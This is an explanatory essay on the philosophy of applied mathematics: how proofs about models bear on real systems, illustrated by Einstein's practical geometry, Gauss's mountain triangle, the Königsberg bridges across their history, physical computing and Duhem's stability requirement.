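# Why mathematical theorems do not apply directly to real things, and how proofs about models bear on real systems

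## What is a theorem about?

A mathematical theorem is a statement that follows logically from a set of premises. The premises describe an abstract structure, such as a triangle with perfectly straight sides, a network of points and links, or a computer program with unlimited memory. To use a theorem to make decisions about real things such as bridges, maps, computer chips and ciphers, people must also claim that the real thing resembles the abstract structure closely enough for the conclusion to carry over. Evidence can support or overturn that claim, but no proof can settle it. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers argued about this issue in geometry around 1900. Computer scientists faced it when they began to prove theorems about programs, and it now arises in debates over whether anyone could prove an AI system safe.

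An *axiom* (or postulate) is a statement that a theory assumes without proof, for example that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. A *proof* is a chain of statements in which each is either a premise or a consequence of earlier ones. For example, from "all primes other than 2 are odd" and "*n* is a prime other than 2", it follows that "*n* is odd". A *theorem* is a statement at the end of such a chain, for example that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees.

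A *model* is an abstract structure that stands for a real system. The computer scientist Lamport remarks in *Composition* that an engineer designing a bridge makes a mathematical model of it and reasons about the model rather than the bridge itself. An *idealisation* is a feature of a model that its makers know to be false of the real system. Einstein's *Non-Euclidean Geometry and Physics* (1925) gives what must be one of the oldest examples, the point in early geometry, which was a body whose size one ignored.

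In computing, a *specification* is a precise written statement of what a system should do, for instance that a sorting routine returns the numbers it received in ascending order. An *implementation* is the code or device built to meet the specification, such as forty lines of C that sort the numbers. Like a bridge, a running program is not a mathematical object, so a theorem about it also needs a mathematical stand-in. Lamport (2000), in *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, uses the set of all the system's possible behaviours as the stand-in, where a behaviour is one course that a run of the system might take.

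### If the premises, then the conclusion

To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, we draw a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. This line makes an angle with each of the other two sides, and by Euclid's parallel postulate these two angles equal the triangle's other two angles. Together with the angle at the corner they form a straight line, so the three add up to 180 degrees. The proof uses no measurements and no particular triangle. It applies to everything that satisfies the axioms, and to nothing else.

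The philosopher of science Hempel (1945), in *Geometry and Empirical Science*, put this in general form. Every theorem, he argued, can take the shape

(P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ) → T

where the left-hand side asserts all the postulates jointly, T is the theorem in its customary wording, and the arrow stands for logical implication. So a proof does not establish that T is true. It establishes that T is true provided the postulates are. This is where the special certainty of mathematics comes from, and Hempel is blunt about the price. Deduction only brings out what the premises already contain, even if nobody had noticed that it was there. No measurement can ever refute the conditional, and for the same reason the conditional conveys no fact about the world.

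Geometry does not seem to establish that its postulates are true, so the "if" in its theorems should stay. Mathematicians in the nineteenth century built consistent geometries in which Euclid's parallel postulate is false. The angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees in hyperbolic geometry and more than 180 degrees in elliptic geometry. *The Principles of Mathematics*, Bertrand Russell's 1903 book, calls Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry "equally true" because in each of them the mathematician asserts only implications.

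The other consideration concerns the words. Hempel asks what would happen if one replaced "point" and "straight line" throughout by "object of kind 1" and "object of kind 2". A competent logician who had never heard of geometry could still check every proof. David Hilbert, whose axioms of 1899 set the modern standard, had made the same point in a letter to the logician Gottlob Frege, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* reproduces. Suppose, Hilbert wrote, that by his points he means some system of things such as "love, law, chimney-sweep", and that the axioms hold of them; then Pythagoras' theorem holds of them as well. Russell turned the thought into a joke in 1901, when he defined mathematics as the subject "in which we never know what we are talking about". (He later admitted, according to the MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, that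 his editor had pressed him to make the article romantic.)

This strictness has a practical purpose, which is to keep unstated facts about physical objects out of proofs. Euclid sometimes fell short of it. To prove that two triangles are congruent when they agree in two sides and the enclosed angle, he moves one triangle and lays it on top of the other. Hempel observes that nothing in Euclid's postulates allows this. The step is convincing because everyone has seen solid objects keep their shape when moved. Euclid's proof relies on this fact without stating it, so the conclusion is no more certain than the fact. Hilbert therefore made part of the proposition an axiom.

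Frege rejected Hilbert's account. He held that a mathematical theory has a definite subject matter, as geometry is about figures in space, and that its axioms are true thoughts about that subject, which it makes no sense to reinterpret. If Frege is right, the triangle theorem is a truth about space rather than a conditional. A surveyor needs the same evidence on either view, but at a different place in the argument. On Frege's view, the surveyor has to know that the axioms are true of space before relying on the theorem, whereas on Hilbert's the surveyor has to know that space satisfies the axioms before applying the theorem to it.

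A stronger doctrine, deductivism, holds that mathematical truth consists in following from axioms. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, any consistent formal axiom system of the usual kind for arithmetic leaves some sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. Since neither such a sentence nor its negation follows from the axioms, the deductivist must apparently count both as false, although most mathematicians take one of the two to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* calls this a formidable challenge. Someone who believes that some arithmetical truths cannot be proved can still accept Hempel's conditional, because it is a claim about what a proof establishes, not about what mathematical truth is.

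Russell (1903) argues in *The Principles of Mathematics* that applying a theorem to a real thing requires a new premise, that "this particular entity satisfies the hypothesis in question". His example is "The space that exists is Euclidean." We can call such a premise a *bridging assumption*, meaning a claim that a real system matches its model in the respects that a conclusion depends on.

### Einstein's two geometries

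The best-known treatment of this question is Einstein's 1921 lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, *Geometry and Experience*. Einstein asked how mathematics, a product of thought independent of experience, can suit real objects so well. He answered that the propositions of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality, and "as far as they are certain, they do not refer to reality". He then separates two disciplines that are both called geometry, so the line is not a paradox in context, although people often quote it as one.

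In what Einstein calls *purely axiomatic geometry*, the axioms are free creations of the human mind, and the words "point" and "straight line" stand for empty schemata. Its theorems are certain but have no bearing on rods, strings or plots of land. But people took up geometry to learn about such things (the word means earth-measuring). Einstein says that to apply geometry to them again, we need only add the proposition that solid bodies can be arranged in the same ways as bodies in three-dimensional Euclidean geometry. The theorems then become predictions about, for example, what happens when somebody lays rods end to end. The result is *practical geometry*, which Einstein regards as the most ancient branch of physics. It rests on induction from experience as well as on logic.

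The added proposition is a bridging assumption in Russell's sense, and it states openly what Euclid had silently assumed from experience of solid bodies. Einstein reports that he could not have arrived at general relativity without seeing that this assumption can be false. In a rotating frame of reference, the Lorentz contraction (the shortening of moving rods) makes rigid bodies fit together in a way that breaks Euclid's rules. The assumption also needs evidence. Practical geometry presupposes that two measuring rods that match once will match always and everywhere, whatever has happened to them in between. The corresponding assumption for clocks is that two that tick at the same rate side by side will do so again whenever and wherever they meet. Einstein cites atoms as evidence, since they are natural clocks. Atoms of one element agree very exactly in the frequencies of the light they emit,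 which one would not expect if their rates depended on their separate histories.

An obvious objection is that no rigid bodies exist, since real rods expand when warm and bend under load. Einstein presents the conclusion that the mathematician Henri Poincaré drew from this, using G for geometry and P for the whole body of physical laws. Only G and P together imply anything about real things, so experiments test the sum G + P and never G alone. Whatever the measurements are, one can keep Euclidean geometry by adjusting the physics, for example by supposing that some force has bent the light rays or stretched the rods.

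Einstein concedes that Poincaré is right in the long view, since rods and clocks are complicated assemblies of atoms, and a finished physics would derive their behaviour instead of assuming it. He denies that this matters much for present practice, because an experimenter can determine a rod's temperature and other conditions accurately enough to use it as a rigid one. Hempel replies to Poincaré's expectation that physicists would always keep Euclidean geometry because it is the simplest. He argues that they have to simplify G and P together, and that with general relativity the simpler total turned out to contain a non-Euclidean geometry. Both replies seem sound, but neither refutes the part of Poincaré's argument that matters most here, which is that a failed prediction does not by itself show which of the assumptions behind it was wrong.

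### One theorem on different ground

Suppose we treat the Earth as a sphere and take "straight line" to mean an arc of a great circle that is a shortest route over the surface between two places. Any two great circles meet, so there are no parallel lines. The proof that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees starts by drawing a parallel line, so it doesn't work here. The angles of a triangle on the sphere always add up to more than 180 degrees.

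How much more is itself a theorem, which Vanderbei proves in *Girard's Theorem* by counting areas. Extend the three sides of the triangle to full great circles. At each corner two of these circles bound a pair of opposite lunes, regions shaped like the peel of an orange segment, and a lune with angle θ (in radians) has area 2θR². The six lunes cover the whole sphere, but they cover the triangle three times over, and its twin on the far side three times as well. Adding up, with angles α, β, γ and area A,

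4R²(α + β + γ) = 4πR² + 4A, so that α + β + γ − π = A / R².

Since π radians are 180 degrees, the left-hand side of the last equation is the amount by which the sum of the angles exceeds Euclid's figure. This amount is called the *spherical excess*, and it depends only on the triangle's area and the sphere's radius. Cook (2021), in *spherical excess*, credits the discovery to Thomas Harriot in 1603 and gives the example of a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, 90 degrees apart. This triangle covers an eighth of the Earth's surface, an area of πR²/2, so its excess is π/2, or 90 degrees, and its three right angles add up to 270 degrees.

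A triangle of 100 square kilometres, about the size of a small town and its fields, has an excess of 100 / 40,590,000 when R = 6,371 km, or roughly 0.0000025 radians. This is about half an arcsecond (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The table compares these two triangles with two that surveyors measured in the early nineteenth century.

| Triangle | Area in km² | Excess over 180° |
|---|---|---|
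| North Pole and two points on the equator | 63.8 million | 90° |
| Brocken, Hohehagen, Inselsberg (Gauss) | about 2,900 | 14.85 arcseconds |
| A larger triangle in Krayenhoff's Dutch survey | about 300 | 1.5 arcseconds |
| A small town and its fields | 100 | 0.5 arcseconds |

The survey figures come from the historian Scholz's *C.F. Gauß' Präzisionsmessungen terrestrischer Dreiecke und seine Überlegungen zur empirischen Fundierung*. In the Dutch survey, a single direction had a typical error of 2.7 arcseconds, too large for the Earth's curvature to be detected in any one triangle. Carl Friedrich Gauss's survey of the kingdom of Hanover in the 1820s was precise enough to detect it. His three mountains form a triangle whose longest side is about 105 km. The calculated sum of its angles was 180° 0′ 14.853″ and the measured sum was 180° 0′ 14.211″, a difference of 0.64 arcseconds.

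Euclid's theorem comes through all four cases untouched. None of these triangles satisfies its premises, so none can be a counterexample to it. What varies is how badly the ground fails to fit. Someone who assumes a flat Earth is wrong by 90 degrees about the polar triangle and by an undetectable amount about the town, and would have used the same valid proof both times. (That a small misfit in the premises leads to only a small error in the conclusion is a piece of luck with triangles, and not every theorem is so forgiving.)

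The sphere is also a model, because the Earth is slightly flattened. Gauss calculated how the flattening affected his large triangle. On a perfect sphere, each corner would receive a third of the excess, or 4.9512 arcseconds. On the flattened figure, the shares were 4.9510, 4.9511 and 4.9513 arcseconds. These differences were far smaller than the error in his best measurements, which was about a tenth of an arcsecond, so he could go on using the sphere.

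The angle sum of the triangle formed by the same mountains also depends on what one takes a straight line to be. The sides of the triangle in the table are arcs along the curved surface. The surveyor's lines of sight run straight through the air from summit to summit, and the angles of the triangle they form should add up to 180 degrees if space itself is Euclidean. Hempel reports that Gauss set out to test this and found agreement within experimental error. Historians have disputed the story since 1972, when Arthur Miller called it a myth. Scholz defends it, partly on the word of a friend of Gauss's, and partly because a curvature of space would have altered the angles Gauss measured by about as much as the angles between the lines of sight. Whatever Gauss intended, his figures limit how far space near the Earth's surface could depart from Euclid's. Russell pointed out in an essay on Euclid's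 axioms that measurement might prove that space is not Euclidean but could never prove that it strictly is, because other kinds of space come as close to Euclid's as one likes.

Gauss needed a theorem, a choice of what should count as a straight line, and measurements with known errors before he could assert anything about three mountains. Similarly, anyone who applies a theorem to a bridge or a running program needs grounds, beyond the proof, for claiming that the real thing satisfies the premises. If it does not quite satisfy them, they also need to know how wrong the conclusion can be, which the proof does not establish either.

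## How does anyone get from a theorem to a claim about a real thing?

Gauss represented three mountains as the corners of a triangle on a sphere, calculated what the angles should add up to, and compared the answer with his instrument readings. Most uses of mathematics outside mathematics follow the same steps: represent the real thing in a model, derive a result about the model, and interpret the result as a claim about the real thing. *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics* (Bueno and Colyvan, 2011) calls these steps immersion, derivation and interpretation.

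Nguyen and Frigg (2017), in *Mathematics is not the only language in the book of nature*, give the example of a population of rabbits. Someone counts the rabbits, watches them breed, and writes nₜ for their number at time t, with the rule

nₜ₊₁ = 2nₜ

for each new generation, which arrives every six months. That is the immersion. The derivation is arithmetic: two rabbits, doubled four times, make 32. The interpretation is that there will be 32 live rabbits in two years. Only the arithmetic has a proof behind it. By the same rule there will be more than two million rabbits after ten years, and that derivation is just as valid, but the food will have run out long before then. Nothing in the rule indicates when it stops being true of rabbits.

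A prominent answer to why arithmetic has any bearing on rabbits is the *mapping account*, as the philosopher Christopher Pincock named it. A mathematical structure, on this account, is a set of objects with relations among them, and it does not matter what the objects are. To apply the structure to a real system is to propose a mapping f that assigns objects in the structure to parts of the system and preserves the relations among them. In the strictest version, an isomorphism, f pairs parts and objects off one to one, and

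a stands in a relation to b in the system if and only if f(a) stands in the matching relation to f(b) in the structure.

If the parts of a system match the objects in a mathematical structure one-to-one, and parts are related exactly when their corresponding objects are, then whatever a theorem establishes about the pattern of relations in the structure also holds in the system. Fewer conclusions carry over under a looser mapping. For instance, if the mapping guarantees only that related parts correspond to related objects, two objects may be related even though the corresponding parts are not.

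Bueno and Colyvan's *inferential conception* keeps the mappings, but the mapping from the mathematics back to the world need not reverse the one from the world to the mathematics. When we calculate where a projectile will land and the quadratic equation has a negative solution, we ignore it. The physicist Paul Dirac chose to treat the negative solutions to his own equation as physically meaningful, and this led to the positron. The algebra alone doesn't show which treatment is right. Bueno and Colyvan also allow partial mappings, to accommodate idealisations.

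Nguyen and Frigg find a gap in both accounts. A mapping of this kind relates two structures, but a field of rabbits is not a set with relations defined on it. Someone must first describe the field in physical terms, deciding, for example, whether unborn rabbits count and when one generation ends and the next begins. Removing the physical content from that description leaves the structure. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that there is no purely mathematical account of a real system, which seems right. Two careful people may therefore extract different structures from the same field.

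### Computers as physical things

A computer turns the usual procedure around. A physicist uses an abstract theory to predict what a physical thing will do, whereas someone with a calculator uses a physical thing to find out what an abstract calculation yields. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, describe both uses with one square diagram. Along the bottom, a device evolves from a physical state p to a later state under a physical process H. Along the top, an abstract state evolves under a calculation C. A *representation relation* R links the physical states to the abstract ones. The device performs the calculation when the two routes from the bottom left corner to the top right agree closely enough:

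R(H(p)) ≈ C(R(p)), to within a tolerance ε.

*Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) uses this condition to separate a system that computes from one that is just "doing its thing".

To add the binary numbers 01 and 10 on a circuit, a user encodes them as voltages, lets the circuit settle into a new state, and decodes that state as 11. Working the sum on paper also gives 11, so the diagram commutes for this input. The rule for encoding and decoding comes from the theory of the components, which describes currents and how they change with voltage.

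Once the builders trust the diagram, they no longer run both halves. That is the benefit of having a computer, but it also means that in ordinary use nobody checks whether the two halves still agree. The builders' trust rests on theory and on the cases somebody has checked. A person could check all 16 possible pairs of inputs to an adder for two-bit numbers, but an adder for 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, which is far too many to check.

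When the routes disagree, what people correct depends on their purpose. In an experiment, the mismatch counts against the theory. In computing, people treat the calculation as correct and the device as faulty, so *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes getting the diagram to commute as debugging the physical system. That includes debugging how people load programs and data and read the output, because a correct circuit with mislabeled lamps still gives wrong answers.

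### What engineers assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state the step from model to reality as a formula. Their subject is cyber-physical systems, machines such as drones and self-driving cars in which software controls physical processes. They write w for the real system, e for the environment in which it operates, m for the model, and x for material that its makers prepared in advance, such as training data. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of m and x, and a proof can establish it. An *operational guarantee* G is a property of w and e. An assumption A concerns all four together, abbreviated as u, and it has to be a claim that could be true and that observation could show to be false. With ⊨ for "satisfies", the schema is

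(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G).

A is a bridging assumption. One of their examples concerns monitors that attach statistical error bounds to a system's predictions. The theorem behind the bounds requires the system's operating data to follow the same distribution as the calibration data. If a company calibrates a car's monitor in a dry summer and sells the car in Norway, the theorem remains true but the bounds may be worthless. Engineers can test for such a shift, but passing the test on a finite sample does not prove that there is none.

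Li and colleagues call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their formula makes it part of a sufficient one. The formula is the better guide, because a car may still keep to its lane when the assumptions fail. Its makers have only lost their reason to expect it to. The formula also requires A to be strong enough to extend the conclusion from the model to the real system, so leaving out a needed assumption can undermine the inference as much as including a false one.

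To find out what researchers write down, Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance (safeguards that work while a system is running). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could receive several labels, so the shares below are out of 637 labels.

| Kind of assumption | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | the chosen abstraction, its fidelity, properties of neural networks |
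| External constraints | 19.0% | surroundings, human behaviour, faults, outside tools such as simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | dynamics, limits of motors and brakes, timing, starting states |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | sensor noise and delay, reliability of detection |

The modelling figure includes both properties of the chosen mathematical representation, which account for 35.5% of all labels, and claims that the model is faithful to the real system over its stated range, which account for 14.3%. The labels therefore concern the mathematics used in the papers about two and a half times as often as whether it fits the real system.

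The assumptions authors leave vague are mostly about how the machine perceives its surroundings. Safety is the most common guarantee (27% of the labels for guarantees), and a car that fails to detect a pedestrian is unsafe even if it steers well. Yet assumptions about perception make up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than of the support for performance guarantees. Explicit assumptions about neural networks are rare. Most authors treat a network as a generic function, for example a smooth one, so when a guarantee fails it is hard to tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety guarantees also hold only if the system starts within a declared set of states, a condition that someone who reads only the main result could easily miss.

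One of the surveyed papers does better, because anyone with the machine's logs can check its assumption. It proves safety on the condition that at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements go missing. Li and colleagues excluded assumptions such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could refute them, so their count omits the vaguest assumptions. They also chose papers with clear guarantees and from a range of venues, so the percentages describe that selection and may not hold for industrial practice.

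### Seven bridges

In the examples so far, the model leaves out something that might matter, but in the famous case of the Königsberg bridges it seems to leave out nothing. The Prussian city of Königsberg, now Kaliningrad in Russia, stood on two banks of the river Pregel and two islands, connected by seven bridges. The puzzle was to find a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler at first doubted that the question belonged to mathematics, but in 1735 he showed that there is no such walk.

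Euler argued that a walker uses up two bridges each time he enters a piece of land and leaves it again. So every piece of land must have an even number of bridges, except perhaps the two where the walk starts and ends. The island of Kneiphof had five bridges, and the other three pieces of land had three each. All four numbers are odd, so no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Conversely, such a walk exists if the bridges connect all the land and no more than two of the numbers are odd. Euler thought this part too easy to need a full proof, and a posthumous paper by Carl Hierholzer supplied one in 1873.

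There is no friction to neglect here, and no measurement error, since the seven bridges can be counted exactly. But the conclusion that nobody could take such a walk through the city still depends on several claims about the city. There must be no other way over the water, such as a boat. People on foot must be able to use every bridge, and to get from any bridge to any other on the same piece of land. The bridges must also stay where they are until the walk is over.

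In *The Six (or Seven) Bridges of Kaliningrad*, Mallion (2007) traced the bridges through old guidebooks, then visited the city, and found that some of these claims had later become false. A map from around 1800 shows a ferry between Kneiphof and the north bank, and anyone who counts it as a bridge can complete the walk. The table gives the number of crossings at each piece of land.

| Year | Kneiphof | South bank | North bank | Lomse island | Is a walk possible? |
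|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1736 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| About 1800, with the ferry | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 1876 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| 1938 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 2000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No |
| February 2006 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

Euler's theorem stayed the same while changes to the bridges made the walk possible, then impossible, then possible again. The walk first became possible in 1876, when a railway bridge that apparently also took pedestrians joined the two banks, and a contemporary listed 48 different routes. Popular accounts tend to credit the bombing of the Second World War instead. War damage and later demolition removed two of the Kneiphof bridges, but on Mallion's figures this alone would have left two land areas with an odd number of bridges, so the walk would still have been possible. It became impossible when another bridge, the Kaiserbrücke, came down in the mid-1980s,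 and possible again when a footbridge replaced it in 2005.

Before travelling, Mallion had worked from a road map downloaded from the internet, which showed eight bridges and implied that a walk existed. Two of the bridges turned out to end in mid-air, abandoned by their builders. Without them, each of the four land areas had an odd number of bridges, so no walk was possible. But the map also lacked a new footbridge that made a walk possible again, and he completed it. The map was right that a walk existed only because its errors cancelled. It was still wrong about where the walk ended, because a route starting on Kneiphof had to finish on the north bank, not on Lomse island as the map implied.

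Counting the bridges also requires deciding what counts as a bridge. A motorway now passes above Kneiphof, with steps down to the island, so it can count as one bridge from bank to bank or as two that meet on the island. In 2006 this choice made no difference to whether the walk was possible. But whether to count the railway bridge can matter. Leaving it out of the table's row for 2000 changes the numbers to 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the walk becomes possible. Three other researchers, whom Mallion cites, do leave it out. So two people could agree about the theorem and all the physical facts of the city, and still disagree about whether the walk is possible. Nguyen and Frigg raised the same difficulty about rabbits, that the structure comes from how someone describes the things.

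### Does the theorem apply directly?

Franklin (1994), in *The Formal Sciences Discover the Philosophers' Stone*, uses the Königsberg bridges to argue that mathematics can be both certain and about reality, which Einstein denied. He sees no need for an idealisation or a separate model, because Euler's theorem covers anything with a certain arrangement of parts, and the bridges had that arrangement. One can build a graph with the same arrangement out of sets, but the theorem is true of the bridges as directly as it is of the sets. The history supports him, since Euler reasoned about land and bridges, and the graph now printed in textbooks was first published in 1892.

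Franklin argues that the connection between the arrangement of the bridges and the possible walks is necessary and holds of the real bridges, even though the city's layout is contingent. Similarly, scarlet things must be red, even though it is contingent whether anything is scarlet. If the contingency of the layout ruled out necessity in the first case, the contingency of scarlet things would rule it out in the second. He adds that checking a proof also involves perception. A reader can mistake one symbol for another as easily as a tourist can miscount bridges, so the risk of misperception is no reason to rank proofs above claims about bridges.

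Most of this seems correct, and it is a good reason not to say that theorems are only ever about abstractions. A universal theorem applies to whatever meets its premises, including bridges. But Franklin's account still only makes a conditional necessary, namely that if the bridges have this arrangement, then there is no walk. To drop the "if", someone has to find out that the bridges are arranged this way. Franklin accepts this, writing that a claim in physics has two sources of uncertainty, the theory and the observations needed to apply it, and that mathematical proof removes only the first. He also grants that the gap between model and reality varies, from almost nothing for bridges to hopeless for the stock market. He disagrees with Einstein about where the necessity lies, but a city engineer would have to make the same inspection whichever of them was right.

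How narrow the gap is, even for bridges, depends on how one looks. A map misled Mallion, and an afternoon on foot put him right, which supports Franklin's confidence in plain perception. However, part of what Euler's conclusion needs is a negative claim, that there is no other crossing anywhere, and nobody can confirm that from a single spot. Moreover, misreading a proof and miscounting bridges differ in one respect that Franklin's comparison leaves out. If Euler's proof was correct in 1735, it is correct now, whereas a correct count from 1735 was out of date by 1876. (Franklin was replying in part to the philosopher James Fetzer, who had used the gap against proofs about computer programs.)

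### Could someone prove that the model fits?

A proof of the bridging assumption would need a bridging assumption of its own. Suppose someone tries to prove that the bridges are the only way across the Pregel. They might model the river's depth and currents, the local boats and the strength of swimmers, and derive that no pedestrian can cross except by a bridge. This is a theorem about a more detailed model, and applying it to the Pregel requires the assumption that the model fits the river. In the notation of Li and colleagues, a proof of A is itself an abstract guarantee about a larger model that includes a representation of the real system, and applying this guarantee to the real system requires a further assumption A₂. A proof of A₂ would need an A₃, and so on.

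*Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) makes the same point about physical computing. A model or program, "however low-level", is still a representation of the device, not the device itself. The representation relation is therefore neither mathematical nor logical, because it connects the model to a physical object. Vos (2021), in *Structuralism and the Quest for Lost Reality*, discusses the corresponding problem for philosophers who describe science in terms of structures. They set out to relate a model to the world but end up relating it to another mathematical structure, which seems to leave the world out. Vos argues that they can solve this problem in their own terms. Still, explaining how a model can represent a river does not give us a reason to believe that a particular model of the river is accurate.

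A simpler argument does not rely on models, so it holds even if, as someone who agrees with Franklin might reply, the regress arises only for people who insist on putting models between theorems and real things. If all the premises of a valid proof are necessary truths, so is its conclusion. It is not a necessary truth that Königsberg had seven bridges, since the city could have built six. So any proof of a claim like this has at least one contingent premise. That premise may follow from others, but at least one of those must be contingent too, so at some point someone has to observe the real thing.

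We can still draw conclusions about real bridges, because in practice the regress stops wherever the evidence is good enough for the purpose. For a Sunday walk, counting the bridges is enough. A further round of modelling can also be useful, because it can replace an assumption that is hard to check with one that is easier. For example, it is difficult to establish by observation that nobody can get across the water, but much easier to establish that the water is four metres deep and there are no boats.

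### If the world were a mathematical structure

The regress assumes that physical things and mathematical structures are different kinds of thing. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects this assumption. In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), he hypothesizes that an external physical reality exists completely independently of humans. He argues that this implies that the reality is a mathematical structure, if that term is defined broadly enough. The usual view is only that mathematics describes the world.

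The inference is open to doubt. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014) grants Tegmark that an independent reality must have a description free of subjective ingredients, but argues that this shows at most that the physical world *instantiates* a mathematical structure, as the bridges of Königsberg instantiate a graph without being one. A further argument would be needed to show that the world *is* a mathematical structure. Some people also reject the premise that an independent reality exists. Tegmark mentions solipsists and certain adherents of the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, who hold that there is no reality without observation.

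If Tegmark is right, however, the world is itself a mathematical structure, the kind of thing theorems are about. The fit between a city and a graph would then be a relation between two mathematical structures. A proof could in principle establish that relation, which would end the regress. The argument from contingency would also need restating, because the facts about a mathematical structure could not have been otherwise.

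But the proof would be available only to someone who already knew the whole structure and where to find the city in it. In *Shut up and calculate* (2007), Tegmark contrasts the view of a bird, which surveys the structure from outside, with that of a frog living inside it, as people do. He also expects a simple theory of everything to describe a great many universes, so specifying ours would take extra information, "like a multiversal telephone number". The theory cannot supply this number, so we have to work out what we can of it by observation, including whether somebody rebuilt the Kaiserbrücke in our Kaliningrad.

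## Does a conclusion survive when its premises are only nearly true?

Observation can show that a real thing comes close to satisfying a theorem's premises, but rarely that it satisfies them exactly. Gauss's mountains did not stand on a perfect sphere, and he could ignore this only because he had calculated how little it changed the angles. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, first published in 1906, that physics needs this kind of calculation whenever it uses mathematics. He considered a deduction useless to a physicist if it shows only that one proposition is exactly true when another is exactly true. He thought physicists also need a proof that the conclusion stays approximately true when the premise is only approximately true.

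Duhem called an exact statement inside a model a theoretical fact, and what an instrument can establish a practical fact. A thermometer that cannot resolve a fiftieth of a degree does not distinguish 9.99, 10 and 10.01 degrees, so these three incompatible theoretical facts correspond to the same practical fact. A reading therefore corresponds to a bundle of theoretical facts. To predict anything from it, one has to put the entire bundle through the calculation and check whether the results are still close enough together to count as one practical fact.

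His main example is the formula that relates the melting point of ice to pressure. Suppose a gauge reads 10 atmospheres and is accurate to a twentieth of an atmosphere, so the true pressure lies between 9.95 and 10.05. The melting point falls by about 0.0075 degrees per atmosphere, so the predicted melting points differ by less than a thousandth of a degree, too small a difference to show on a thermometer that reads hundredths. With a crude gauge that cannot separate pressures less than ten atmospheres apart, the predictions spread over 0.075 degrees, and the same thermometer might give any of several readings. Only someone with the better gauge can therefore use the formula to predict the reading.

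### A particle on a bull's forehead

Duhem argued that some deductions remain useless however accurate the measuring instrument is. His example came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 studied a particle sliding without friction on surfaces that curve like a saddle at every point. Duhem pictures one of these surfaces as the forehead of a bull whose horns and ears stretch out to infinity. The particle's exact starting position and direction determine its whole path. Some paths circle one horn forever, some alternate between horns and ears in a regular pattern, and others run off along a horn or an ear and never come back.

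From some starts, the particle circles the right horn for ever. Any region around such a start, however small, also contains starts from which the particle escapes along whichever horn or ear one chooses. Measuring the start more precisely only increases the number of times the escaping paths circle the horn before they leave. Duhem concluded that for a physicist the question whether the particle escapes "will always remain unanswered".

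That is slightly overstated, because a sufficiently good measurement could establish that the particle will escape, though none could establish that it will stay. A particle escaping along a horn passes the narrowest ring around it after a finite time and cannot return from there. So if the exact start leads to escape, every start close enough to it does too.

Duhem suspected that the same difficulty affects the question of whether the planets will orbit the Sun forever. Astronomers know the planets' positions and speeds only within some error. Perhaps every planet stays in orbit for some of the exact values within that error, while for others a planet eventually escapes. If so, no deduction from the measurements could show that the planets will stay.

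Even exact data would not settle every such question. Guillaume (2011), in *On the Philosophical Import of Some Accomplishments of Newton da Costa*, discusses Duhem's example alongside a theorem that da Costa and Francisco Doria proved in 1991. According to the theorem, if the standard axioms of set theory are sound about arithmetic, some motion in the plane is ergodic (roughly, it covers the available space evenly in the long run) but cannot be proved ergodic from those axioms, even with perfect data.

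### Fletcher's principle of stability

In *The Principle of Stability*, Fletcher (2020) develops Duhem's requirement into a general rule. Under this rule, we may infer that a real thing has a property of its model only if all sufficiently similar models also have it. Such a property is called a *stable property*.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the earlier example, the number of rabbits doubles every six months, so it follows the rule nₜ₊₁ = rnₜ with r = 2. Among rules of this form, unlimited growth is a stable property of the rule with r = 2, because it occurs for every r above 1. But all these rules leave out the food supply, so the fact that they all give unlimited growth is no evidence that real rabbits will multiply without limit.

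The rule also implies that nobody can infer that a model is exactly right, unless it has no close neighbours, because the models next to it are by definition not exactly right. For example, Russell remarked that measurement could never prove space to be strictly Euclidean.

Whether a property is stable depends on which models count as similar. Fletcher makes this precise with topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with closeness. A topology assigns each model sets of models around it, called neighbourhoods, and a property of the model is stable if it holds throughout at least one of them. The modeller has to choose the topology, because mathematics alone does not determine the right one. This means deciding which models describe situations possible in the case at hand, and which differences between them matter for the purpose.

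For example, if two bodies fall with the same acceleration but one starts a millimetre per second faster, the extra speed puts them a centimetre further apart after ten seconds and would put them about 31 kilometres further apart after a year. Whether similar starts produce similar histories therefore depends on how long the histories must stay close to count as similar. Up to any fixed time, the bodies stay close if the difference in speed is small enough, but any difference at all would eventually put them far apart.

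Hadamard later introduced the idea of a well-posed problem, which in its modern form has exactly one solution, and that solution changes continuously with the data. His own sliding particle meets these conditions, yet Duhem used it as his example of a hopeless case. There is no conflict, because the continuity holds over any fixed stretch of time, whereas Duhem asked about all future time. Fletcher thinks both men would have accepted the comparison over limited times as the appropriate one for astronomy, because nobody can observe whether two histories stay close for ever.

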